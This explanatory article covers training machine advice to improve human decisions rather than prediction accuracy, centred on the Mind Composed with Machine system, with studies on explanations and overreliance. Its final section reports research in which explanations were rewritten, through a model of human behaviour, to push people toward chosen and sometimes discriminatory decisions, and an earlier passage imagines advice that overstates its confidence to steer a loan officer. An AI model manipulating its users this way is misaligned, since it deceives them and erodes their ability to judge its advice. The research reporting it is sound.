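# Training machine advice to improve human decisions rather than machine predictions

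## How advice can improve decisions without being the most accurate

Machine advice is information that a computer model gives to a person, the decision-maker, who makes the final decision. For example, a hospital's model estimates how likely a patient is to be readmitted, and a doctor uses the estimate to plan the discharge. A lender's model estimates whether an applicant will repay, and a loan officer uses that to approve or refuse the loan.

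Developers usually build machine advice in two separate steps. They train a model to predict outcomes as accurately as possible, then show its predictions to the decision-maker. The training doesn't depend on who will read the predictions or what that person will do with them. Some researchers have instead tried to train or adjust the advice so that the person's own decisions are as good as possible. Advice here means anything the machine shows about a case, such as a prediction, a picture, a confidence score, a shortened list of options, or a tip.

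Training advice to improve human decisions, rather than to be accurate, makes sense only if the most accurate advice doesn't always produce the best decisions. Predictive accuracy is how often the machine's own prediction is right. Decision quality is how good the person's final decisions are, measured against what turned out to be true or best. Raising predictive accuracy often raises decision quality, but it isn't guaranteed to.

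### Prediction loss and decision loss

Notation from *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans* (Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2020) makes the difference exact. The paper introduced Mind Composed with Machine, a system that learns how to present a case to a person.

Let x be the machine's information about a case, such as the details of a loan application, and let y be the outcome, such as whether the borrower repays. The decision-maker takes an action a, and a loss ℓ(y, a) measures how bad that action was given the outcome. In the simplest version, the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. The machine shows the decision-maker advice γ(x). The function h describes how she turns what she sees into an action, so her action is h(γ(x)). If she also has side information s, facts about the case that the machine lacks, her action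 is h(γ(x), s).

Ordinary training looks for a predictor f that minimises the prediction loss:

E[ℓ(y, f(x))]

Here E means the average over cases, and the prediction f(x) counts as the action it implies ("will repay" means "approve"). The alternative looks for advice γ that minimises the decision loss:

E[ℓ(y, h(γ(x)))]

Showing someone a prediction is a special case of giving advice, where the advice γ(x) = (x, f(x)) contains both the case and the prediction. If the decision-maker always follows the prediction, then h(x, f(x)) = f(x), the decision loss equals the prediction loss, and the most accurate model also gives the best advice. If she ignores the machine completely, training it cannot change the decision loss.

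Most people fall somewhere between these extremes, and for them the two objectives differ. A machine error does no harm when the decision-maker would have correctly overruled it, but it has its full effect when she has nothing else to go on. The prediction loss weighs both errors equally because it does not include h.

The decision loss is hard to use in practice because h is unknown. A designer has to query real people, which is slow and expensive, or build a model of them. People may also change their habits once they get used to an adviser. Hilgard and colleagues assume that h is fixed, or that it describes how people decide after they have adapted.

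### An invented example

In a made-up example, a decision-maker faces 100 cases, 50 familiar and 50 unfamiliar. Alone, she is right on 95% of the familiar cases and 55% of the unfamiliar ones. She can get advice from one of two models. Model A is right on 85% of both kinds. Model B is right on 70% of the familiar cases and 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

| Who decides | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases | All cases |
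|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Model A alone, or a person who always obeys it | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Model B alone, or a person who always obeys it | 70% | 95% | 82.5% |
| Person who follows A on unfamiliar cases only | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| Person who follows B on unfamiliar cases only | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Model A's predictions are 2.5 points more accurate than model B's. But B is better by 5 points for a person who consults the model only on cases she finds too difficult, because B's errors fall on cases where she doesn't need help.

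B can be the better adviser even if she sometimes follows it on cases she knows well. Suppose she follows the model on every unfamiliar case and on a fraction q of the familiar ones. Her accuracy is then 90 − 5q per cent with A and 95 − 12.5q per cent with B, so B is better when q is below 2/3 and A is better when q is above it. The choice of model therefore depends partly on her habits, and it can change if she grows more deferential over the years.

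*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) makes the same argument using trained classifiers and real data. It considers a person who either accepts a recommendation or solves the case herself. In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) state the general design principle that a slightly less accurate system that people understand and trust may produce better decisions overall.

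The example also shows complementarity, which means that person and machine together do better than either does alone. She reaches 95% with model B, compared with 75% for her alone and 82.5% for the model alone. Turchi and colleagues report from meta-analyses that people usually do better with machine help than without it, but that complementarity is rare.

### Predicting, then explaining

The decision-maker in the example knows which cases are hard for her and consults the model only on those. Real software usually shows a prediction for every case, so the user has to judge each time whether it is wrong. The standard remedy is to add an explanation, such as highlighting the words that pushed a classifier towards "positive", colouring the part of an image that mattered most, or printing a paragraph of reasons from a language model. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues,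 2020) describes the hope that a nonsensical explanation will make the user suspect the prediction is wrong.

Hilgard and colleagues object to the whole arrangement. They argue that it reduces people to auditors of an expert machine, and that people who feel this loss of control tend to resist the predictions or even go against them. Their more important objection is that the method cannot adapt to how people use predictions, so it cannot correct for people's systematic errors.

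Explanations might help people catch wrong advice and so reduce overreliance, which means following machine advice when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been right. Many experiments use a looser measure. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), for instance, measures the percentage of the machine's wrong predictions that people accept, which includes cases where the person would have been wrong anyway.

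Bansal and colleagues set out to address a flaw in earlier studies. Those studies had found that machine predictions with explanations made people more accurate, but in every one the machine alone did better still. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1% unaided and 74.6% with help, while the machine alone scored 87.0%. When the machine is more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often looks like an improvement. Bansal and colleagues therefore picked test items on which people and the machine were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Some participants saw the machine's recommendation with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation.

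On the beer reviews, unaided people scored 82% and the machine 84%. People who saw the recommendation and its confidence scored 89%, higher than either alone, which is called complementarity. With highlighted words added to explain the recommendation, they scored 88%. No form of explanation significantly beat the plain confidence score on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the machine was right but less accurate when it was wrong, so the average changed little. On the book reviews, explanations instead helped by 5% on the machine's mistakes, possibly because people could easily spot most of those mistakes unaided.

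Language models now write explanations far more fluent than highlighted words, but the pattern mostly holds. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) showed 320 people GPT-4o's predictions about whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned above a threshold. People who also read a neutrally worded explanation followed the predictions more often than those who saw only the prediction. Much of the increase came on wrong predictions, and accuracy did not change. Explanations written to persuade did no better than the neutral ones.

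Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars in German listings were reasonable or too high. Each participant judged 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, and the researchers had chosen the listings so that the advice was right on 75% of them. Half the participants also read written explanations. These raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. With explanations, people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% without them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

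Decisions improved by about 3 percentage points, which is weak support for explanations, although the researchers count it as support. When an adviser is right three times in four and there are only two possible answers, a person who agrees more often, without telling good advice from bad, gains half a percentage point of accuracy for every extra percentage point of agreement (0.75 gained, 0.25 lost). Mishra and colleagues themselves interpret the result in much the same way.

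They also tested a second kind of openness by showing half the participants the separate verdicts that the model had formed from the photographs and from the technical data, as well as its overall verdict. These participants followed right advice more often than the others (74.7% against 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). Seeing all the extra information barely improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad. Those who saw only the overall verdict followed right advice 11.6 percentage points more often than wrong advice, and for those who saw everything the gap was 12.8 points.

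Experiments that record a person's answer before the advice appears come closer to the strict definition of overreliance. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases where the participant's first answer was right and the machine's suggestion was wrong. When a text explanation accompanied the suggestion, participants with no experience of AI gave up their right answer 73.3% of the time. Among experienced participants, the rate was highest with bar charts, at 59.0%. Professional training does not remove the problem. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists made 24 classifications, first unaided and then with a machine's advice. Their accuracy rose by 3% where the advice was correct and fell by 7% where it was incorrect.

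### When an explanation does help

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide whether to check advice by weighing the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong, so many won't bother to read an explanation that takes about as much work as doing the task. To test this, they gave people mazes with four possible exits and a simulated AI that named the right exit 80% of the time. In one condition, the screen also highlighted the AI's path, which ran through a wall when the AI was wrong.

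The highlighted path made no difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on the largest, a 50 by 50 grid. A maze that size is laborious to solve, but it is easy to follow a coloured line until it hits a wall. In further experiments, overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to follow, and also fell when a correct answer paid more.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) concludes that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the prediction, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the explanation looks like. This fits the used-car example, because a person can check whether a highlighted path crosses a wall but cannot tell from a paragraph about mileage and paintwork whether a price is fair.

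It may also account for the split result in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which reports one experiment on abstract visual puzzles and another on LSAT questions. The machine was right on six out of ten items in both. On the puzzles, seeing any machine prediction raised accuracy from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%, and explanations had no measurable added effect. People who read a language model's reasons recovered from only 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance.

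The same kind of help worked on the LSAT questions. People who saw only the prediction scored 48.5%, while people who also read the model's reasoning scored 72.5%, above the model's own 60%. Recovery from wrong answers rose from 27.5% to 47.5%. An LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument, so a reader can compare the model's reasoning with the text.

This is the best recent result for explanations, but each group had only 20 people. There was also no unaided group, so the experiment shows a team beating the machine but cannot establish complementarity. Most of the improvement still came from compliance, since 16 of the 24 points gained came from following right answers more often and 8 from correcting wrong ones. The content of the explanations evidently matters as well as the task, because Bansal and colleagues had found no benefit from explanations on LSAT questions.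 Cohen and colleagues gave those older expert-written explanations to one of their groups, which scored 55.5%.

Other evidence is consistent with Fok's theory. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess an AI fact-checker and let them open the source documents behind each verdict. Participants overwhelmingly named those documents as the most useful feature, whether the verdict was right or wrong and whether or not an explanation came with it. Finding the documents useful doesn't mean that participants made better decisions with them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations did help clinicians overall, counting both the right recommendations they accepted and the wrong ones they rejected.

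Explanations can improve people's judgement when they make the advice easy to check, and a designer with such a task should probably use them. In other tasks, their main effect is to make people agree with the advice more often. In both cases, the explanation does not change the underlying prediction, which is still the one that minimised the prediction loss.

### Why a person decides at all

In the used-car experiment, the average participant scored between 62% and 67%, depending on the group, and the machine scored 75%. On accuracy alone, it would have been better to let the machine decide. There are three main reasons to keep a person in charge anyway, though not all of them apply in every setting.

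One reason less accurate advice can lead to better decisions is that people may have side information, which the model lacks. A doctor can order another test or ask the patient a question, and the answer may never reach the model. Even if the model predicts better than she does from the recorded data, she may judge the actual patient better once she has that answer. The best advice for her may therefore be whatever she can most easily combine with what she is about to find out. Participants in the used-car experiment saw the same photographs and specifications as the machine, so they had little side information to use.

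In many high-stakes settings, the law or professional ethics also requires a person to answer for the decision. Some rules specify what that person must be able to do. In the United States, software that advises clinicians avoids regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out. One is that the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. Similarly, the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limits and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. That requirement is not yet in force. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a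 recent amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another.

Both rules depend on the assumption that a person who can see the reasons for advice can judge it. The experiments suggest that this is true for some tasks but not for many others.

The last reason is that people want to use their own judgement. They might value this for its own sake, but it also affects results. Hilgard and colleagues cite evidence that people who lose control over a decision become reluctant to use predictions, and that their joint performance with the machine then declines over time.

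Machine advice can affect human agency, which covers three separable things. The final say is the power to act, even against the advice. Understanding is the ability to make sense of the advice and judge its quality. Skill is the ability to do the task well, which matters most when the machine is wrong or unavailable. A clerk who approves whatever appears on the screen has the final say but may lack understanding and skill; Turchi and colleagues warn against systems that turn people into such "rubber-stampers". A doctor could understand every recommendation and still get worse at diagnosis through lack of practice, though working with a machine may also improve a person's expertise. Short experiments reveal little about these changes in skill. Participants in the used-car study took a median of 17 minutes, far too little time for a skill to fade.

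Training on the decision loss does not protect any of the three, because the loss measures only how the actions turn out. Suppose a machine advising a loan officer overstated its confidence whenever it detected that she was about to make a mistake. If she then changed her mind in the right direction, the decision loss would fall, but she would know less than before about how far to trust the machine.

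## Mind Composed with Machine, a system that learns how to present a case

Nobody can minimise the decision loss directly, because h, the person's own way of deciding, is unknown. Hilgard and colleagues proposed a way round this problem in 2019 and presented the final version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2021. Their system, Mind Composed with Machine, shows the decision-maker a transformed version of the case, such as a scatter plot or a computer-generated face, instead of a prediction. It learns from people's actual decisions which version leads them to decide well.

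### Putting a person where the predictor was

A neural network that makes predictions has two parts. The first part, φ (phi), turns the raw data x into a representation, a short list of numbers z = φ(x). The second part, f, computes a prediction from z. The whole network is f∘φ, which means "apply φ, then f". Usually f is simple, often little more than a weighted sum, because training has shaped φ to make the useful information easy to pick out.

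Hilgard and colleagues remove f and put the decision-maker in its place, which gives h∘φ. A person can't do much with a list of numbers like (0.3, −1.2, 0.8), so a drawing step ρ (rho) turns z into something visible. The advice she sees is γ(x) = ρ(φ(x)). Training then looks for the internal weights of φ, written θ, that make people's decisions as good as possible over m past cases with known outcomes:

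min over θ of Σ ℓ(yᵢ, h(ρ(φ_θ(xᵢ))))

Training changes only φ. The designer fixes the form of the picture beforehand, so the method can find a good scatter plot but can't reveal that a bar chart would have worked better.

### Training through a person

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The software calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. For h∘φ, the chain rule of calculus splits this calculation into three factors:

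∂ℓ/∂θ = ∂ℓ/∂a · ∂a/∂z · ∂z/∂θ

The software can compute ∂ℓ/∂a, the effect of the action on the loss, and ∂z/∂θ, the effect of the weights on the representation. It can't compute ∂a/∂z, which is how the person's action would change if the representation changed slightly, because she only approves or refuses the loan, and there is no formula for her decision that the software could differentiate. In principle the designer could show her hundreds of slightly altered pictures and estimate ∂a/∂z from her answers. But existing techniques need queries that take little time and effort, consistent answers, or both, and people answer slowly and inconsistently.

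The solution is a human model, written ĥ ("h-hat"). This is a small neural network that predicts what a person will decide when she sees a given representation. Because ĥ is a formula, the software can differentiate it. Training then goes as follows:

1. Choose starting weights for φ.
2. Take a sample of training cases and turn each one into a picture.
3. Show the pictures to people and record what they decide.
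4. Fit ĥ to those decisions.
5. Hold ĥ fixed and adjust φ so that the decisions ĥ predicts are as good as possible, judged by the true outcomes.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new φ, and stop when another round brings no improvement.

Step 4 uses people's decisions, right or wrong, because it aims to imitate people. Step 5 uses the true outcomes and, because it needs no people, can use far more data. In the loan experiment described below, people judged a few hundred loans in each round, while φ trained on almost 76,000.

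Decisions are collected in more than one round, although a single round would be cheaper, because ĥ needs to be accurate for the pictures that the finished system will show. Those pictures aren't known until ĥ has helped to train φ. Step 5 also moves the pictures away from the ones that people have judged, and ĥ may be badly wrong on the new ones without any sign of the error. Collecting fresh decisions on the new pictures corrects this in the next round.

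For the same reason, ĥ only has to be accurate near the current representations, and even there it only has to get the direction of people's reactions roughly right. Suppose 35% of people would approve a certain loan if they saw a neutral face and 42% if they saw a slight smile, but ĥ predicts 50% and 60%. Both predictions are too high, but ĥ still correctly predicts that a smile raises approval, so training will add smiles for loans that are likely to be repaid. Hilgard and colleagues found that people's accuracy could rise from round to round even when ĥ matched their decisions poorly.

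The procedure is not guaranteed to find the best φ, because gradient descent can settle on a solution that is better only than those near it. The path it takes also depends on who takes part in each round. The starting weights matter because if the first pictures mean nothing to anyone, people answer at random and ĥ has nothing to learn from. The researchers used several safeguards, such as reusing the previous round's decisions early in training and stopping step 5 when ĥ's predictions had become too uncertain.

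### Finding the angle that shows a shape

For the first experiment, Hilgard and colleagues generated 1,000 clouds of 40 points in three-dimensional space. From one angle, the points in each cloud form either an X or an O, but from most other angles they look shapeless. φ set the viewing angle, ρ drew the points as a flat scatter plot, and participants had to say whether the cloud was an X or an O.

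Twelve computer science students went through a training phase and then a testing phase, each with up to five rounds of 15 plots. The system updated the angle between rounds. In the first testing round, which used a random angle, the students were right 68% of the time. By the fifth round their accuracy had risen to 91%, and three-quarters of them had reached 100%. They never saw a prediction, and nobody told them whether their answers were correct.

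Most of the improvement seems to have come from the better angle rather than from practice. Students did only 3 percentage points better in the first round of the testing phase than in the first round of the training phase, and both rounds came before the system had adjusted the angle.

The researchers also tried starting φ from a conventional classifier that could already tell every X from every O, but people couldn't read the resulting plots. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that a representation can allow perfect predictions without helping people decide. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that picks the view in which the data are most spread out, didn't produce readable plots either.

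Sometimes the system adapted to an individual. A student who associated straight lines with the letter X could lead it to choose any angle that put many points along a line, even if no X was visible.

The task was easy for the method, though, because the researchers built the data so that a perfect view existed, and that view showed shapes everyone can recognise. Loan data has no angle from which a bad loan looks like a familiar shape.

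The 2019 version also included an experiment on film reviews, which the final version leaves out. Participants had to judge whether a review was positive or negative from a few of its words. They were right 76% of the time with words chosen by Mind Composed with Machine, close to the 78% that a conventional classifier achieved from full reviews, but only 65% of the time with words chosen by LIME. LIME is a popular explanation method that finds the words with the most influence on a classifier's prediction. These were often useless to a reader, and the word it most often offered as a sign of a negative review was "movie".

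Hilgard and colleagues trained this system on simulated human answers and used real people only for the final test. The simulation gave strong weights to words with an obvious positive or negative meaning and weak weights to the rest. This crude model of readers was good enough because it's easy to guess how people react to a word like "gifted". The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME, which is meant to explain a classifier, not summarise a text.

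### Loan advice from a face

The largest experiment used real loans from Lending Club, an American lender. Participants saw a few details of a loan application and decided whether to approve it. A decision counted as correct if they approved a loan that the borrower later repaid or refused one that the borrower defaulted on. About half the loans in the data had ended in default, so guessing would be correct around 50% of the time.

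The advice was a realistic facial avatar that varied in about ten ways, including happiness, sadness, trustworthiness, age and direction of gaze. The researchers told participants that the face belonged to a computer assistant and did not show the applicant, and they excluded anyone who failed a quiz on this point. They did not say what any expression meant. Statisticians have drawn data as faces since the 1970s, using hand-written rules to link each variable to a feature. In this experiment, φ instead learned the link from people's decisions.

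Hilgard and colleagues chose faces because people read them quickly, without effort and in similar ways. A face can also vary in many respects at once, so it can carry more information than a single risk score. They added a second goal to φ's training to stop it from producing just one happy face and one sad face. Another network reconstructed the loan details from the face, and training penalised φ when the reconstruction was poor. This kept the faces varied but reduced accuracy somewhat.

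The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They made about 5,000 decisions over six rounds, with new workers in each round. The starting faces were random, and workers who saw them did worse than workers who saw no face, which shows that people were paying attention to the faces. Accuracy then rose steadily.

| What the decision-maker had | Accuracy |
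|---|---|
| Loan details only | 57.5% |
| Loan details and an avatar, after six rounds | 69% |
| Loan details and the machine's predicted probability | 70% |
| Machine alone | 73% |

The avatars raised accuracy by 11.5 percentage points over the loan details alone, a large improvement for advice that contained no explicit recommendation. But they did no better than an ordinary prediction, and the machine alone beat both. The prediction was also much easier to train because it required no human decisions.

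These figures probably describe groups rather than individuals. Several workers judged each loan, and the researchers appear to have scored the majority answer. If so, a single worker may well have been less accurate than the figures in the table.

Hilgard and colleagues had not expected the avatars to do better than predictions. They thought that accuracy with predictions would be an upper limit for this experiment, because the workers weren't experts and had no reason to reject a good prediction. Professionals are more inclined to override a machine's advice with their own judgement, so a prediction might help them less. This is plausible, but the experiment included no professionals, so it can't test the idea. The machine also had every loan detail that the workers had, so they could hardly have improved on its advice except by luck.

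The researchers stated a more modest goal, which was to show that an abstract picture can convey the same information as a prediction while requiring people to think, and that people use such a picture differently from a number. They offer two main pieces of evidence.

#### The shuffled faces

The researchers tested whether the faces conveyed only a prediction, with a smile for "approve" and a frown for "refuse". They shuffled the faces among the loans for which ĥ predicted approval, and separately among those for which it predicted refusal. Each loan then had a face made for a different loan but pointing to the same decision as before. If the faces conveyed only a yes or a no, the shuffle would not have affected accuracy. Accuracy fell, so the faces conveyed more than the predicted decision.

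The faces could still be conveying a single score. A very safe loan might get a broad smile and a borderline one a faint smile, and swapping them would also destroy useful information. Hilgard and colleagues reply that no single facial feature matched people's decisions closely. The best one accounted for 36% of the variation in average decisions, whereas the predicted probability accounted for 73% in the group that saw it. But several features could combine into one scale, for instance if safer loans had happier, younger and more trustworthy faces.

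Other details also suggest that risk was a large part of what the faces conveyed. When the researchers tried to recover loan details from the faces, they did best with the interest rate, recovering 79% of its variation, and lenders generally charge riskier borrowers higher rates. One worker described the faces as a simple scale, with a happier face meaning a better chance of repayment, but another found them more complicated and was confused by expressions that seemed "disingenuously happy".

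The researchers didn't directly test the learned faces against a face whose smile simply grew with the predicted probability. If people did equally well with both, the expensive training would not have improved accuracy.

#### What people said they relied on

After the task, 83% of the workers who saw avatars said they had relied on the loan details at least as much as on the advice, compared with 47% of those who saw predictions. Hilgard and colleagues take this as a sign that avatars leave people more involved in the decision.

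Other results from the same survey cast doubt on that reading. In the 2019 version, workers who said they relied mainly or only on the loan details were right 51% of the time in the first round and 65% in the sixth. The kind of loan details they saw had not changed between those rounds, but the faces had improved. Hilgard and colleagues list three possible explanations. The workers may have misreported what they did, the faces may have influenced them without their noticing, or only people who were good at reading loan data may have gone on ignoring the faces once they became helpful.

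If the faces influenced people without their noticing, the 83% figure measures only how independent people felt. A number on a screen is obviously advice, so a person can decide to discount it. A facial expression is harder to discount because people react to faces automatically, which is why the researchers chose them.

### The cost of training with crowd workers

Training with people in the loop was unusual when this work appeared. Hilgard and colleagues knew of only one earlier project that had used human responses as feedback for a learning system in this way, and its researchers had given up on training with Mechanical Turk workers.

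Part of the difficulty was convincing workers that anything was at stake in approving an imaginary loan. Paying bonuses for good performance made no meaningful difference. Inattention was another problem. The researchers cite an estimate that about a quarter of Mechanical Turk workers do several tasks at once or take breaks in the middle of one. Automated programs posing as workers were also a concern. The researchers therefore accepted only workers in the United States who had completed at least 5,000 tasks with an approval rate above 98%, and made them pass a reading test and a CAPTCHA.

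All this makes the decisions noisy, and noise does more damage here than in an ordinary experiment, because careless answers blur the final result and also go into ĥ, which then steers φ in the wrong direction for the next round. The mix of workers on the site also changes over time, so ĥ may learn from one population and φ may then be used with another.

The expense also kept Hilgard and colleagues from training many versions of the network and keeping the best, as developers usually do, because each version would have needed its own human participants. They had to settle on a design early, after trying it on simulated data and on themselves.

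The choice of task was limited too. Training requires true outcomes, but in many convenient datasets the labels are human opinions, such as whether a review sounds positive. People are already good at such tasks, which leaves little for the advice to improve. Tasks whose outcomes don't depend on opinion, like lending and diagnosis, tend to need experts, who are expensive and hard to recruit in large numbers.

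### Leaving room for what the doctor knows

The last experiment dealt with side information. Hilgard and colleagues simulated emergency room doctors instead of using human participants, because they thought non-experts would struggle to beat a prediction even with extra facts.

The machine knows four yes-or-no facts about each patient: diabetes, cardiovascular disease, race and income level. The doctor also knows s, a number from 0 to 3 for how long the condition progressed before the patient arrived. The true risk is

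y = diabetes + cardiovascular disease + s

and a patient is at high risk if y is more than 3. Race and income have no direct effect on risk. They do correlate with s, for example because some groups have worse access to care and so arrive later.

The machine's advice is a score, made by multiplying each fact by a coefficient and adding up the results. The doctor sees both the score and the coefficients, and training can change the coefficients. A model trained for accuracy gives weight to race and income because they help predict the delay, which isn't one of its inputs.

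In this example, a patient has diabetes and cardiovascular disease, with race coded 1 and income coded 0. For simplicity, the accuracy-trained model gives all four facts a coefficient of 1. Its score is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3, so it has in effect used the patient's race to guess a delay of 1. A model without race and income gives a score of 2. The table shows what happens with each model if the actual delay was 1 or 2.

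| | Delay of 1 (true risk 3, not high) | Delay of 2 (true risk 4, high) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-trained score alone | 3, right | 3, wrong |
| Accuracy-trained score plus the doctor's knowledge of the delay | 4, wrong | 5, right |
| Score without race and income, plus the doctor's knowledge of the delay | 3, right | 4, right |

If the doctor accepts the accuracy-trained model's score, she misses patients who waited unusually long, but if she adjusts it for the delay, she counts the delay twice. This is because the score already includes an estimate of the delay based on race and income. A model that leaves out race and income predicts less accurately on its own, but the doctor can add what she knows about the delay and get the right answer both times.

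#### Learning about facts the machine never sees

Finding those coefficients in training requires a human model that accounts for the delay, but the data don't record the delay. Hilgard and colleagues use the outcome instead. If the machine has identical data on two patients but their outcomes differ, something else must have differed between them, and the doctor may have known about it.

In general, suppose that for a given x the side information determines the outcome through some function, y = g(s). Someone who knows x and y can then work backwards to s. In the emergency room this is simple subtraction:

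s = y − diabetes − cardiovascular disease

In real cases, the outcome y rarely reveals s completely, but it often gives partial information about it. Without y, the best possible human model predicts the doctor's average decision over every value that s might take. With y, the model can average over only the values of s that fit that outcome, which predicts her decision better.

In the experiment, ĥ therefore receives the outcome as an extra input. It learns from the doctors' decisions to estimate the adjustment a doctor makes to the score, based on x and y, and how willing she is to make one at all, given the model's coefficients. The outcome is needed only during training, because the doctor has the real s in front of her when the finished system is in use.

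#### Results with four kinds of doctor

The results depend on how doctors respond to the model, so the researchers tried four assumptions. An "always" doctor adds the delay to every score, and a "never" doctor accepts every score unchanged. An "or" doctor becomes less likely to add the delay as the coefficient on either race or income gets larger, because she suspects the score already reflects it. A "coarse or" doctor does the same but knows only whether the delay was at least 2. The accuracy-trained model alone was right 89.0% of the time.

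| Simulated doctor | With the accuracy-trained model | With Mind Composed with Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Or | 89.4% | 100% |
| Coarse or | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Never | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Always | 67.4% | 100% |

The "always" doctor shows how much harm accurate advice can do. Her double counting lowers accuracy to 67.4%, more than 20 points below the model she consults. For the "or" doctor, training removed race and income from the model, and she then added the delay every time. The method did not help the "never" doctor, because she doesn't make the adjustment it could leave to her.

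The perfect scores follow from how the researchers set up the problem. Risk is an exact sum, and the doctor knows the delay exactly and adds it with the right weight. The simulation shows that the method can find the right coefficients when doctors behave like this, but provides no evidence that they do. Real doctors might not look at coefficients, or might adjust for the wrong things. The simulation also has no doctor working without the model, so it can't establish complementarity.

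The paper's main text describes diabetes, cardiovascular disease and the delay as independent, but the formulas that generate the data, given in the appendix, link both diseases to race and income, which also affect the delay, so the three are correlated. The correlation shouldn't affect the perfect scores, because the correct sum is the same either way, but it could change how well the accuracy-trained model does.

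### People who change as they use the advice

The loan experiment could not test the assumption that h is fixed, because the researchers recruited new workers for every round. Its results apply to people in their first 40 decisions. A loan officer would see thousands of faces. She might learn to read them better than a beginner, or she might notice a misleading pattern and stop looking at the faces. Either way, ĥ would be out of date, and someone would have to collect new decisions and retrain the system.

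Research on machine assistants suggests that people's past experience does matter. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes a method for training assistants to help a person whose goal they have to infer. The researchers compared eight human models and found that one with a memory of earlier events predicted people's actions better than one that used only the current situation. In Mind Composed with Machine, ĥ uses only the current picture. The *AssistanceZero* researchers also consider it unclear how to obtain a good human model. They tested each assistant with all the human models it had not trained on, to see whether it could cope with people who behaved differently. Hilgard and colleagues did not run a test of this kind.

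### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the three experiments. Hilgard's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning for Humans* (2021), presents the same experiments. Other researchers have developed parts of the idea in different ways.

The closest successor, *Pragmatic Image Compression for Human-in-the-Loop Decision-Making* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2021), keeps real people in the training loop but gives them a different task. It aims to shrink image files while keeping whatever people need to act. The system shows each user either an original image or a compressed one, chosen at random, and records what the user does. One network learns to guess from the action which version the user saw. The compression model learns to keep the first network from telling the two apart, so that people act on the compressed image as they would have acted on the original.

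When people picked out cars that looked cheaper than $20,000, the system kept each car's shape and sportiness but changed its colour and background. When they judged whether a car was dark or light, it kept the colour and changed the pose. The images used between a quarter and a half as much data as those from comparable methods. In a driving game, 12 players got much further along the road than with compression that ignored their behaviour, and about as far as with uncompressed images. Reddy and colleagues had trained that version on a single pilot player, so people's reactions were similar enough for one person's data to work for the others.

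These results with real people are better than the avatars achieved, but the goal was easier. The system doesn't need the right answer, because it is only meant to preserve the decisions people would have made anyway, so it can't correct their mistakes. Reddy and colleagues also took shortcuts to save their participants' time. They started from an existing image generator, trained only the part that chooses which features to keep, and limited the process to two rounds. They suggest that full training would suit websites, which have a constant supply of users and already run experiments on them.

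Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, collected decisions once instead of in repeated rounds, and fitted a human model to them. Between 42 and 80 people took part in each of four tasks: predicting someone's income, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, spotting biased text, and spotting toxic text. Participants saw a machine's recommendation and an explanation that gave a score for each feature of the case. Some of the explanations were randomly changed so the human model could learn from a wider range of explanations than people would normally see. This addresses the same problem as repeated rounds, but with a single round of data collection.

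Li and Yin then kept the recommendations unchanged and used the human model to rewrite the explanations, so that people would be more likely to reach a chosen decision. The only restriction was that the scores still had to add up in favour of the machine's recommendation. For each case, they chose the decision favoured by a statistical combination of human and machine judgement, which was usually more accurate than either alone. On three of the four tasks, new participants who saw the rewritten explanations made significantly more accurate decisions than those who saw standard ones. The exception was toxic text, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

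This is stronger evidence than the loan experiment that training advice on a human model can beat ordinary advice. The improvement came from changing explanations, which earlier experiments had found to do little for accuracy. But the rewritten scores were no longer explanations, because the method chose the numbers that the human model predicted would work, without looking at how the machine had reached its recommendation.

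The same technique worked for harmful ends. Li and Yin rewrote the explanations to push people towards predicting high incomes for men and low incomes for women, and reoffending for black defendants but not for white ones. People made significantly less fair decisions on both tasks. They rated the manipulated explanations as no less transparent or useful than the standard ones, whether the manipulation was meant to help or to harm. Hilgard and colleagues had warned in 2019 that methods like their own could be used to persuade people.

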